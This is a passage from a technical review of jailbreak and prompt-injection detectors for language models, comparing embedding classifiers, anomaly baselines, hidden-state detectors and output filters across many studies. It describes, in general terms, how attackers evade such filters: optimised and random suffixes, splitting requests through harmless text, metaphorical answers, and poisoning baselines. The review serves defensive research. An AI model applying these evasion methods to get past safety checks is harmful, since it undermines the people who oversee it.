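Soon afterwards, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), two researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested a wider range of methods in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, first released in December 2024. They used 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks. Most came from a corpus that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, had gathered from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. The corpus covers December 2022 to December 2023 and contains 1,405 jailbreaks that people had posted.

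Galinkin and Sablotny trained their classifiers on 80% of the prompts and kept 20% for testing. For each of four embedding models, they tried a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. They also tried lookup with one to ten neighbours. The table shows the best classifier for each embedding model and the two best lookups.

| Method | Embedding model | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
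|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Random forest | Meta | 0.829 | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Random forest | NVE5 | 0.824 | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 0.824 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Lookup, 1 neighbour | NV-Embed | 0.793 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Lookup, 10 neighbours | NV-Embed | 0.754 | 4.1% | 12.6% |

The F1 scores are close, but lookup with one neighbour caught more attacks than the best forest and flagged over three times as many harmless prompts. At one attack per thousand prompts, about 8% of the forest's flags would be actual attacks, compared with 3% for lookup. But the table has only one threshold for each method, so it doesn't show how many attacks the forest would catch if it flagged as many harmless prompts as lookup did.

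Embedding models also differ in how much text they accept. The Meta and NVE5 models take at most 512 tokens, while the average jailbreak in the corpus has 555. An operator has to truncate longer prompts or embed the remaining text separately. The Snowflake model takes 8,192 tokens, yet the forest trained on its embeddings did only slightly better, so the opening of a hand-written jailbreak may be enough to recognise it. A classifier that sees only the opening would miss an adversarial suffix at the end of a long prompt.

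The results changed a great deal on other test sets. Galinkin and Sablotny compared their two forests built on permissively licensed embedding models with public detectors, including Meta's PromptGuard. The ToxicChat test set contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and the JailbreakHub test set contains prompts that people had shared online.

| Test set | Filter | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
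|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | Forest, Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Own test set | Forest, NVE5 | 0.824 | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| Own test set | PromptGuard | 0.452 | 19.7% | 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | Forest, Snowflake | 0.283 | 0.2% | 81.3% |
| ToxicChat | Forest, NVE5 | 0.333 | 4.6% | 29.7% |
| ToxicChat | PromptGuard | 0.529 | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| JailbreakHub | Forest, Snowflake | 0.960 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
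| JailbreakHub | Forest, NVE5 | 0.619 | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| JailbreakHub | PromptGuard | 0.303 | 50.7% | 4.5% |

The two forests performed almost equally well on their own test set but very differently on the others. On ToxicChat, the Snowflake forest missed 81% of the labelled jailbreaks, while the NVE5 forest missed 30% but raised many more false alarms. An operator who set a threshold on one collection of prompts could not have predicted either result. Galinkin and Sablotny thought that slightly too many prompts in ToxicChat are labelled as jailbreaks, but a slight excess can't explain an 81% miss rate.

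### How much of the 0.96 is memory

Galinkin and Sablotny considered JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three tests, and their main result is the Snowflake forest's F1 of 0.96 on it. But JailbreakHub is Shen and colleagues' name for the framework they used to collect their corpus, so the test has the same source as most of the training data.

The training data and the JailbreakHub test set probably overlap heavily. A copy of the corpus's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists two releases, from May and December 2023. The training data included the 1,405 jailbreaks in the December release. The error rates on JailbreakHub fit a test set of exactly 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, which suggests that the test used the May release. Another of the training collections also has 666 jailbreaks, and Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, note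 that its creator drew them from the same corpus. The number of jailbreaks fell by 617 when Galinkin and Sablotny combined their sources and removed duplicates.

Since 80% of the combined data went into training, the forest was probably trained on about four-fifths of the JailbreakHub jailbreaks. If it detected all of those and 78% of the rest, the same rate as on its own test set, its recall would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 78% = 95.6%, close to the reported 95.65%. The overlap could therefore explain the 0.96 without any improvement on unseen attacks, though this doesn't prove which prompts overlapped. The 0.83 is a better estimate of how the forest handles new prompts from familiar sources. ToxicChat is the only one of the three tests with a clearly different source.

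Other public detectors have the same problem. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, a data collection built for a thesis, reports significant overlap between the training sets of several jailbreak classifiers and the prompts that open-source tools use to test those classifiers.

In *AttentionDefense*, a Microsoft study, Siska and Sankaran (2025) trained random forests on 1,400 jailbreaks from one benchmark. They tested them on 269 from a separate corpus by Shen and colleagues, and on 577 new ones that a team of language-model agents had written and repeatedly improved. Siska and Sankaran set each threshold so that more than 99% of flagged prompts were jailbreaks.

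With OpenAI embeddings, F1 fell from 0.85 on the known jailbreaks to 0.67 on the new ones. At such high precision, that means recall fell from about 74% to 50%. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, F1 only fell from 0.76 to 0.74, so it did better than the OpenAI embeddings on new jailbreaks despite doing worse on known ones. The harmless test prompts were 2,000 questions like those people type into a search engine. These are easy to tell from a long jailbreak, so the same thresholds would probably raise more false alarms on varied traffic.

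### Fine-tuning the embeddings

Galinkin and Sablotny suggested that training a separate classifier on embeddings from an unmodified general model works better than fine-tuning a whole language model as a detector. Their comparison can't settle this, because the fine-tuned detectors had different training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found instead that a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, clearly outperformed every combination of separate features and classifier it tested.

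Qiu and Li combined the two approaches by fine-tuning an embedding model and then classifying prompts only by their distance to prototypes. Their training method, contrastive fine-tuning, moves prompts with the same label closer together and prompts with different labels further apart. It takes pairs of prompts, computes the cosine similarity *s* of each pair, and minimises

log( 1 + Σ exp[ λ(*s*ₙ − *s*ₚ) ] )

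The sum runs over every combination of a same-label pair *p* and a mixed pair *n*. With λ set to 20, for example, a same-label pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a mixed pair with 0.3 add almost nothing to the loss. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 12, and training changes the embedding model to reduce it.

Qiu and Li tested this on four benchmarks of harmful and harmless text. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain both plain and disguised requests, BeaverTailsQA contains questions paired with answers, and TomGibbs contains attacks that use word-substitution ciphers. The table gives accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, and includes logistic regression on the same fine-tuned embeddings for comparison.

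| Benchmark | Prototypes, before fine-tuning | Prototypes, after | Logistic regression, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTailsQA | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

On the first two benchmarks, using distances alone nearly matched the trained classifier and needed 69–75% fewer labelled examples, because no data had to be set aside to train a classifier. The detection performance was mostly due to the fine-tuning, without which the prototypes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Qiu and Li also tried to improve the embeddings by separating different kinds of harmful prompt. On WildGuardMix, this made the clusters much neater but detection worse, with AUROC falling from 0.986 to 0.961.

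More than half of the prompts in each of these tests were harmful, so accuracy looks more useful here than it would in ordinary traffic. On WildGuardMix, the prototypes missed 6.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.0% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

Accuracy also fell sharply when Qiu and Li trained on one benchmark and tested on another. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, so transfers between those two were easy. Over the other ten transfers, accuracy averaged 68.0% for prototypes and 66.1% for logistic regression. A filter that flagged everything would have scored between 52% and 63%, depending on the benchmark. Over all twelve transfers, prototypes flagged an average of 33% of harmless text, compared with 47% for logistic regression.

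Whole conversations gave the classifiers more chances to raise a false alarm, because Qiu and Li replayed the TomGibbs conversations turn by turn and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn raised an alarm. Logistic regression flagged all of the harmless conversations, and prototypes flagged 22% when they scored the conversation so far instead of the latest turn. However, the ranking depended on when training stopped, with logistic regression ahead at the previous checkpoint.

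### Few optimised strings in the evidence

These studies mostly concern attacks that people or language models wrote as ordinary prose. Galinkin and Sablotny took only 126 of their prompts, at most 8% of the jailbreaks, from automated attack tools. They did not report recall separately for these prompts. The tools were TAP and the genetic-algorithm version of AutoDAN, neither of which produces gibberish suffixes. Kadali and Papalexakis used the other two sources of NVIDIA's training data for their own detector. They describe these sources as mainly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

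The clearest test on GCG suffixes came earlier, in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, June 2024). The paper's classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, is a fine-tuned DistilBERT, which is a smaller, 66-million-parameter version of BERT.

| Study | Attacks in training | Attacks in testing | GCG suffixes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Harmful requests, some with random or barely optimised suffixes | Harmful requests with random, barely optimised and GCG suffixes | Yes |
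| Ayub and Majumdar | Public prompt-injection collections | Same collections | None mentioned |
| Galinkin and Sablotny | Mostly hand-written, up to 126 from AutoDAN and TAP | Same sources, plus ToxicChat | No |
| Siska and Sankaran | Written by a language model | Hand-written, and written by language-model agents | No |
| Qiu and Li | Plain and disguised harmful requests | Same benchmarks | None mentioned |

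Kim and colleagues first showed that meaningless text can stop a content-based classifier from catching a request. They added random, unoptimised strings to the ends of AdvBench requests. The share caught by a version of their classifier trained without suffixes fell from about 86% to about 27%, and the share caught by an older public classifier fell from about 58% to 2%. The strings barely affected OpenAI's moderation service, but it caught only about 11% of the requests without them and 12% with them.

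To remedy this, Kim and colleagues added random suffixes to both harmful and harmless training examples, so that a suffix was no evidence of an attack and the classifier had to learn to recognise the request despite it. They also trained another version on these examples plus suffixes from a single step of a GCG-like search. They then measured how often harmful requests with fully optimised GCG suffixes got past the classifier and produced a harmful answer from three open chat models.

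| Filter | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Shield, random suffixes | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Shield, random and one-step suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same classifier, real GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So a classifier can withstand GCG suffixes without being trained on finished ones. The training data is also quick to produce, because each random suffix takes less than a tenth of a second to make, compared with 61 to 102 seconds for a GCG suffix on the researchers' machine.

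The GCG test favoured the classifier in some ways. Both the training data and the test included AdvBench requests, so the classifier had been trained on the kind of request it had to detect. Kim and colleagues gave no false-positive rate for this test, and the two suffix-trained versions had an average F1 of only about 0.73 over the ordinary test collections, so they made many mistakes on other text. The method also relies on the harmful request staying readable in front of the suffix, but attacks such as PAIR rewrite the whole prompt. The GCG searches targeted only the chat models, with no attempt to evade the classifier.

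## From 2024: Comparing a prompt with an application's normal traffic

Classifiers trained on known attacks do worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources. When an application has a narrow purpose, a filter can instead compare each prompt with the application's normal traffic. Customers of a bank's assistant ask about cards, payments and loans, so a request for malware is out of place even if nobody has seen its wording before. From 2024, several groups built filters that model harmless text and flag whatever differs from it. This approach is called anomaly detection, or one-class detection when the filter is fitted only to harmless examples. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it detects unusual text, much of which is harmless.

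### From harmless traffic to a threshold

The operator collects harmless prompts, turns each one into an embedding, and builds the application baseline, a statistical description of where those embeddings lie. The operator then scores a second sample of harmless prompts by their distance from the baseline and sets the threshold at a high percentile of the scores, such as the 99th for a target false-positive rate of 1%.

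The second sample is necessary because a baseline fits the prompts it was fitted to too closely, which makes their scores too low. An operator with few prompts can instead leave one out, fit the baseline to the rest, score the missing prompt, and repeat this for every prompt. Small samples also make the threshold imprecise. Only two of 200 prompts lie above the 99th percentile, so one unusual prompt can move the threshold a lot. The operator also has to repeat the calibration when traffic changes, for example after the bank launches a new product.

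The same steps work for groups of prompts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a whole window of traffic with past harmless traffic, and sets the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other. It aims to detect people copying a model by collecting its answers, not jailbreaks. A window can reveal a shift that no single prompt would, but the operator still has to find which prompts caused it.

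### Distance that allows for normal variation

Normal traffic varies a lot in some directions and very little in others, so the same distance from the average can be ordinary in one direction and strange in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For an embedding *x*, with μ as the average of the harmless embeddings and Σ as their covariance matrix, it is

*d*(*x*) = √[ (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) ]

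The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the calculation simplifies to dividing each number's difference from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, which vary independently and average 0 for both a banking assistant and a general chatbot. Roughly, the first number distinguishes one financial topic from another, and the second distinguishes banking from everything else. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5 for the banking assistant, and 4 and 3 for the chatbot. If both numbers follow a bell curve, 1% of each application's harmless prompts have a Mahalanobis distance above 3.03, and both filters use this value as their threshold.

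| Invented prompt | Embedding | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis, banking assistant | Mahalanobis, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a mortgage on a houseboat | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Harmless request for a Python script | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Request for malware with a gibberish suffix | (4, 6) | 7.2 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| Disguised request for help with card fraud | (2, 0.5) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

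The banking filter flags the malware request, but the chatbot's filter lets it through because the chatbot's normal traffic is varied. The banking filter also flags the harmless Python request. Both filters miss the card-fraud request, which looks like ordinary banking traffic.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of distance on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the average gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

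The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because an embedding of 1,536 numbers has over a million distinct variances and covariances. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which makes the estimate more stable by blending it with a much simpler matrix. In its tests on features from hidden states, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts included harmful requests without attack text, so the separation was due to the attack text rather than the harmful subject.

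An isolation forest measures how unusual a prompt is without assuming that normal traffic forms a single cluster. Each of its many trees repeatedly picks one of the embedding's numbers at random and cuts the data at a random value. Unusual points tend to end up alone after a few cuts. Suppose nine banking questions have values between 0 and 1, and a Python request has a value of 10. A random cut between 0 and 10 has a 90% chance of separating the Python request from all the others, while separating two banking questions usually takes several cuts. To score a new prompt, the filter runs it through the trees and averages the number of cuts. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) applies such forests to prompt embeddings, with 2,000 harmless prompts from Ayub and Majumdar's data as the reference.

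### The system prompt as a baseline

A new application has no traffic yet, but it usually has a system prompt, the developer's instructions for its task. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used the system prompt as the baseline. Their detector, built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, takes a system prompt and a user prompt and estimates the probability that the user prompt is off-topic. For example, a request for Python code would be off-topic for a chatbot about healthcare policy.

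One version, the bi-encoder, embeds the two prompts separately with a small model of 33 million parameters, then passes both embeddings through extra trained layers that compare them. The other, the cross-encoder, joins the prompts into one text, so the model can relate their words to each other from the start. The bi-encoder can handle longer system prompts.

The training data was entirely synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated over two million pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off-topic, and the researchers used a small fraction. The table gives results on 17,201 pairs kept for testing.

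| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity to the system prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Cosine similarity missed more than half of the off-topic prompts at the threshold used. An on-topic question may share little wording with the application's description, so a threshold loose enough to admit such questions also admits many off-topic ones. Training on pairs largely solved this, at least for synthetic text. Both trained versions also had an F1 of 0.99 on 326 pairs written by Gemini and Claude models, but real users may write quite differently. The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, but Chua and colleagues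 gave no false-positive rate from that use.

They also paired prompts from safety benchmarks with randomly chosen system prompts. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench, 97% from TrustLLM and 86% from a local collection. The cross-encoder flagged 83%, 78% and 74% respectively. Because the pairing was random, nearly all of these prompts would have been off-topic even if they had been harmless, so the results provide little evidence of how well either model detects attacks aimed at a particular application.

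A further test, on JailbreakBench, is harder to interpret. The bi-encoder distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an F1 of 0.83. But if the harmless prompts were also paired with random system prompts, most of them were off-topic too, and a perfect off-topic detector would have flagged them, so the bi-encoder may have been responding partly to harmful content. None of the results are specifically for GCG suffixes or other optimised strings.

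The method also needs a well-defined task, because nothing is off-topic for a chatbot whose system prompt lets users discuss anything. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also take a baseline from the system prompt, but theirs is based on the model's uncertainty at each token rather than on the topic.

### A clean twin for each email

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower baseline, comparing each email with a clean version of the same email. It defines drift as the cosine distance between the two, so if planted instructions lower the cosine similarity to 0.7, the drift is 0.3.

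The emails came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft dataset of prompt injections against an email assistant. After removing duplicates and emails in other languages, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each email without the malicious instructions but with its ordinary task intact. They used about 86,000 pairs of original and rewritten emails, and a similar number of pairs where both emails were clean. They fine-tuned four embedding models on some of the pairs, so "zero-shot" applies only after this training.

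To set the threshold, they fitted two overlapping bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs, and aimed to flag no more than 3% of clean pairs. They tested the method on 51,603 pairs, half of them injected.

| Embedding model | Injected emails flagged | Clean emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 81.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% | 2.3% |
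| Qwen 2 7B | 94.5% | 2.2% |

Some of these figures are inconsistent. Sentence-BERT's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 0.3% of clean emails, not 1.7%. Its overall recall is also lower than its recall in any of the five attack categories, which ranged from 86.2% to 95.9%. The Llama 3 model exceeded the 3% target under either calculation.

A more basic problem is that a newly arrived email comes without a clean version to compare it with. An operator would have to create one, perhaps by asking a language model to rewrite every incoming email. That would add cost and delay, and the rewriting model would have to process any planted instructions. The test pairs also came from a single rewriting process, so the embedding models may have learned to recognise traces of it.

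The five attack categories were jailbreak, system leak, task override, encoding manipulation and prompt confusion. Some of the emails contained scrambled text or odd symbols, but Sekar and colleagues did not test optimised strings as a category.

### Baselines made from hidden states

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues later tested. Its reference bank contains 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. At each layer of the protected model, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's. It then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

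If the ten nearest references are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful requests are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless references rank 31st to 40th at best, so the average is at least 35.5. In a model with 32 layers, each prompt gets a list of 32 averages, one per layer. An isolation forest fitted to the lists from harmless prompts flags unusual lists. The idea is that a jailbreak starts out close to the harmful request inside it and moves towards harmless prompts in later layers, because the model ends up treating it as acceptable.

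Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four open models with ten attacks: GCG, the genetic-algorithm AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAP, SAA and translation into Zulu. The average AUROC was 0.940, and the AUROC for GCG ranged from 0.929 to 0.981. They also measured how many GCG prompts MTK caught at different false-positive rates. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if one prompt in a thousand were an attack.

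| False-positive rate | GCG prompts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 16% |
| 1% | 74% | 7% |
| 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 1% |

On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.938 against SAA, an attack that finds suffixes by random search. An AUROC this high doesn't guarantee good recall. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar AUROC but almost no recall against a random-search attack on the same model.

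MTK did well on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged only 2% of these. However, they came from the OR-Bench benchmark, which had also supplied 200 of the 800 harmless references, so MTK had a baseline for this style of prompt. Similarly, AdvBench supplied both some of the harmful references and the requests behind the attacks. When the researchers built the bank from one harmless and one harmful collection at a time, the average AUROC was about 0.88. Across three attacks on Llama-2, AUROC rose from 0.838 with a bank of 200 references of each kind to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600.

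FrameShield examines how a request is presented. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an exam, from its framing, such as a scene in a film script. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of prompts that changed either the goal or the framing and kept the other fixed. They then trained a small network to split a model's hidden states into a goal vector and a framing vector.

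FrameShield fits its baseline to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It finds the directions in which these vectors vary most, sets aside the first *r* directions, which account for 80% of the variation, and measures the distance in the rest:

*s*(*x*) = Σ [*uᵢ* · (*v* − μ)]² / λᵢ, for all *i* greater than *r*

Here *v* is the new prompt's framing vector, *uᵢ* is a direction and λᵢ is the variance of the harmless vectors along it. The sum over all directions would be the squared Mahalanobis distance, but FrameShield keeps only the directions in which harmless framings vary little. It flags scores above the 95th percentile. One version uses the model's last layer, and another uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. The second version therefore needs harmful examples for calibration as well as for training the network.

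The attacks were fluent prompts from PAIR and GPT-4.1's variations on them, with no gibberish suffixes. On the larger set of variations, accuracy across eight models was 58–82% for the last-layer version and 74–94% for the other. The last-layer version scored lowest on Llama-2. If half the test prompts were harmless, as in the training data, that score means it flagged about four-fifths of the harmless prompts, although its threshold was meant to flag 5%. On Llama-3, it would have flagged only a few per cent of harmless prompts but missed about a third of the attacks. A threshold set on one harmless sample therefore didn't reliably work on another, even within the same dataset.

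Farzam and colleagues expected FrameShield to work on new goals because it relies on framing. When they held back some goal categories, accuracy rose for some models but fell for others, in one case from 94% to 65%.

### Failures that tests have measured

Several studies found that detectors work less well when the reference prompts don't match the traffic. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used Mahalanobis distance to look for unusual changes in hidden states from one layer to the next, with a baseline of only 200 harmless examples. Their detector flagged from 65.5% of GCG prompts (on Llama-3) to 99% (on two other models). In the jailbreak tests, it also flagged 13–22% of harmless prompts, above the 10% target, which they attributed to the small sample. They also found that a baseline of general instructions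 didn't work for an email assistant or a coding assistant, each of which needed its own examples. Similarly, MTK raised more false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues ran it on real users' prompts.

The tests of the two assistants also show that on-topic text can hide an attack. With matching baselines, Min and colleagues detected all the malicious code planted in emails, where code is out of place. In the coding assistant, they detected all of it on the largest model but only 43% on Llama-3. Planted text instructions stood out in both applications.

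Broad baselines have trouble with plainly worded harmful requests. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe English prompts, using three embedding models and measures of how closely a new prompt's neighbours match the safe ones. When it caught 95% of harmful prompts, the better of the detector's two versions also flagged 16% of safe prompts with AdvBench, 22% with OR-Bench, 45% with JailbreakBench and 59% with HarmBench. These rates are far too high for a filter that blocks prompts by itself.

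### Risks that remain largely untested

Harmless users who write in languages other than English may trigger more alarms, but none of these studies measured how many. Ganguly and colleagues reported AUROC scores of about 0.98 for harmful text in 14 languages with a detector fitted only to English, but the safe prompts in the comparison came from their own English collection. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would do well on the Japanese part of that test. MTK's results on Zulu have the same weakness, because the test had no set of harmless Zulu prompts. The off-topic detector was tested mainly in English, and embedding drift only in English.

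None of the studies followed one application's traffic over time. Chua and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of real prompts and retraining the detector, and Zhang and colleagues recommend refreshing MTK's reference bank periodically. It is unknown how often an operator would need to do this, or how quickly false alarms would build up otherwise.

Refreshing the baseline can also contaminate it, since recent traffic may contain unnoticed attacks. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of 1,000 recent prompts, so that about ten score above it. If the 20 highest-scoring prompts are attacks, the threshold falls in the middle of them, and about half of similar attacks will then pass. An attacker could try to cause this by sending many slightly unusual prompts before the next update. Reviewing the highest-scoring prompts before adding them to the baseline would help,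 but it would miss attacks that already look normal.

There is little evidence on attackers who deliberately imitate normal traffic. Zhang and colleagues ran GCG searches that pulled a prompt's hidden states towards MTK's harmless references and away from its harmful ones. At the setting that produced the most jailbreaks, MTK still caught 76% of the prompts on Llama-2. But those references were general instructions, and none of these studies optimised a jailbreak to read like normal traffic to a narrow application, such as a bank customer's question about a disputed payment.

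## From 2024: Screening the response during and after generation

An attacker can word a jailbreak to resemble an application's normal traffic, but the attack succeeds only if the model's answer contains the forbidden content. A filter on the answer can therefore ignore how the attacker obtained it. A gibberish suffix, a readable suffix and a long role-play all lead to similar answers when they work. If they fail, the model usually refuses, and the filter can safely let the refusal through. However, an attacker may evade the filter by also asking the model to disguise its answer.

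### What a response filter can examine

The simplest filter reads only the answer. The prompt can't directly affect its output, but the filter lacks the context to interpret a coded or ambiguous answer. A transcript classifier, also called an exchange classifier, reads the prompt and the answer together. This provides the missing context but also exposes the classifier to the attacker's text. A filter with access to the protected model can instead use the model's hidden states for each new token, which requires little extra computation.

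The closest equivalent of the prompt classifiers would be a small classifier trained on embeddings of finished answers. Studies of this are scarce, and the nearest is *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which concerns diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, so they have hidden states for the answer before they have chosen its words. The study trained linear classifiers on these states and compared them with a classifier on the prompt. The prompt classifier made most of the detections against PAIR, but it missed many prompts from DIJA, an attack that mixes text with blank positions, that the response classifier caught. Since the answer hadn't been written yet, these results are weak evidence about embedding finished answers from ordinary models. Most of what researchers know about response screening comes from studies of language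 models that read the text and of classifiers trained on hidden states.

### One output filter, three kinds of suffix

A perplexity filter had barely affected Li and Liu's readable suffixes. They also tested a filter on the answers, using Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, to mark each answer safe or unsafe. It blocked 52–56% of cases for every style of suffix. The table gives average success rates over the same 13 models, again with eight suffixes of each kind.

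| Suffix | No filter | Output filter | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 6.1% | 89% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 8.5% | 87% |
| Readable | 76.9% | 17.5% | 77% |

The nearly constant block rate suggests that the filter responds to the answer's content rather than the suffix's wording, so fluent wording is no advantage here. The share of successful attacks that the filter stopped was much higher than the block rate.

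The readable suffixes still did best, probably because they varied more. They tended to fail on different requests, so the attacker had more chances to get a harmful answer that the filter would miss. Some of the remaining successes may be errors by the automated judge, since a second judge confirmed only 73% of a sample of answers that the first had marked as successes.

Despite its better average result, the filter performed poorly on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the hardest models to jailbreak. It lowered the success rate of readable suffixes only from 37.9% to 30.4%, and that of GCG from 4.6% to 3.8%. Li and Liu suggest that the harmful content in this model's answers to their readable suffixes was subtler than in other models' answers.

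### Blocking one narrow subject

A filter might do better if it only had to recognise one kind of harmful answer. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (December 2024) by trying to stop models from helping a user make a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful only if it gave actionable details that went beyond Wikipedia and were sufficient for a lethal device. People judged the answers, because an automated judge could also have been used as the filter, where it would have blocked every answer it judged harmful. The attackers could read every component's prompt and query token probabilities, but could not access model weights.

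Safety training alone did not reliably prevent harmful answers. Every commercial model tested gave harmful answers to at least 20% of hand-tuned requests about one type of improvised device. The researchers also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 known attacks. These versions resisted PAIR, but suffixes found by random search still succeeded against two of them, 97% and 51% of the time.

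They then tested five existing classifiers and built a new transcript classifier with GPT-4o. The new classifier capitalises the transcript and places it between random identifiers, so that an attacker's text is harder to pass off as instructions. GPT-4o works through a checklist, and a separate program blocks the response if GPT-4o answers "yes" to any item or doesn't reply in the expected format.

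The researchers compared the classifiers by the share of ordinary AlpacaEval requests each would refuse if its threshold were low enough to catch every successful jailbreak. They considered a defence to have failed if that share was above 5%.

| Classifier | Reads | Published jailbreaks | PAIR | Improvised device | Prompt injection | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | Both | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
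| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | Both | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | Answer | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 | Answer | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | Answer | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
| New classifier, GPT-4o | Both | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 100% for the new classifier looks worse than it is, because the classifier missed only one of 321 published jailbreaks. It gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so there is no threshold to lower, and the only way to stop the missed attack would be to refuse everything. People in a public challenge also found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used those attacks to improve the classifier's instructions.

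Reading the prompt as well as the answer did not guarantee success, since both versions of Llama Guard 2 did so and failed in four of the five tests. The two GPT-4o classifiers differ in their instructions and checks as well as in what they read, so the study can't show how much reading the transcript helped. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for harmless questions about explosives or chemistry, which are rare among general requests.

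An attack string can still reach an output filter, as the last column of the table shows, but the attacker must also get the protected model to copy it. Wang and colleagues optimised suffixes against the classifiers themselves, and these worked when the model repeated them in its answer.

### Answers that make sense only with the prompt

The AI company Anthropic first paired a prompt classifier with an answer classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways attackers got past this system. Some hid a request from the prompt classifier by scattering its pieces through harmless text. Others had the model answer in metaphors or use innocent names for chemicals, which made the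 harmful content hard for the answer classifier to recognise.

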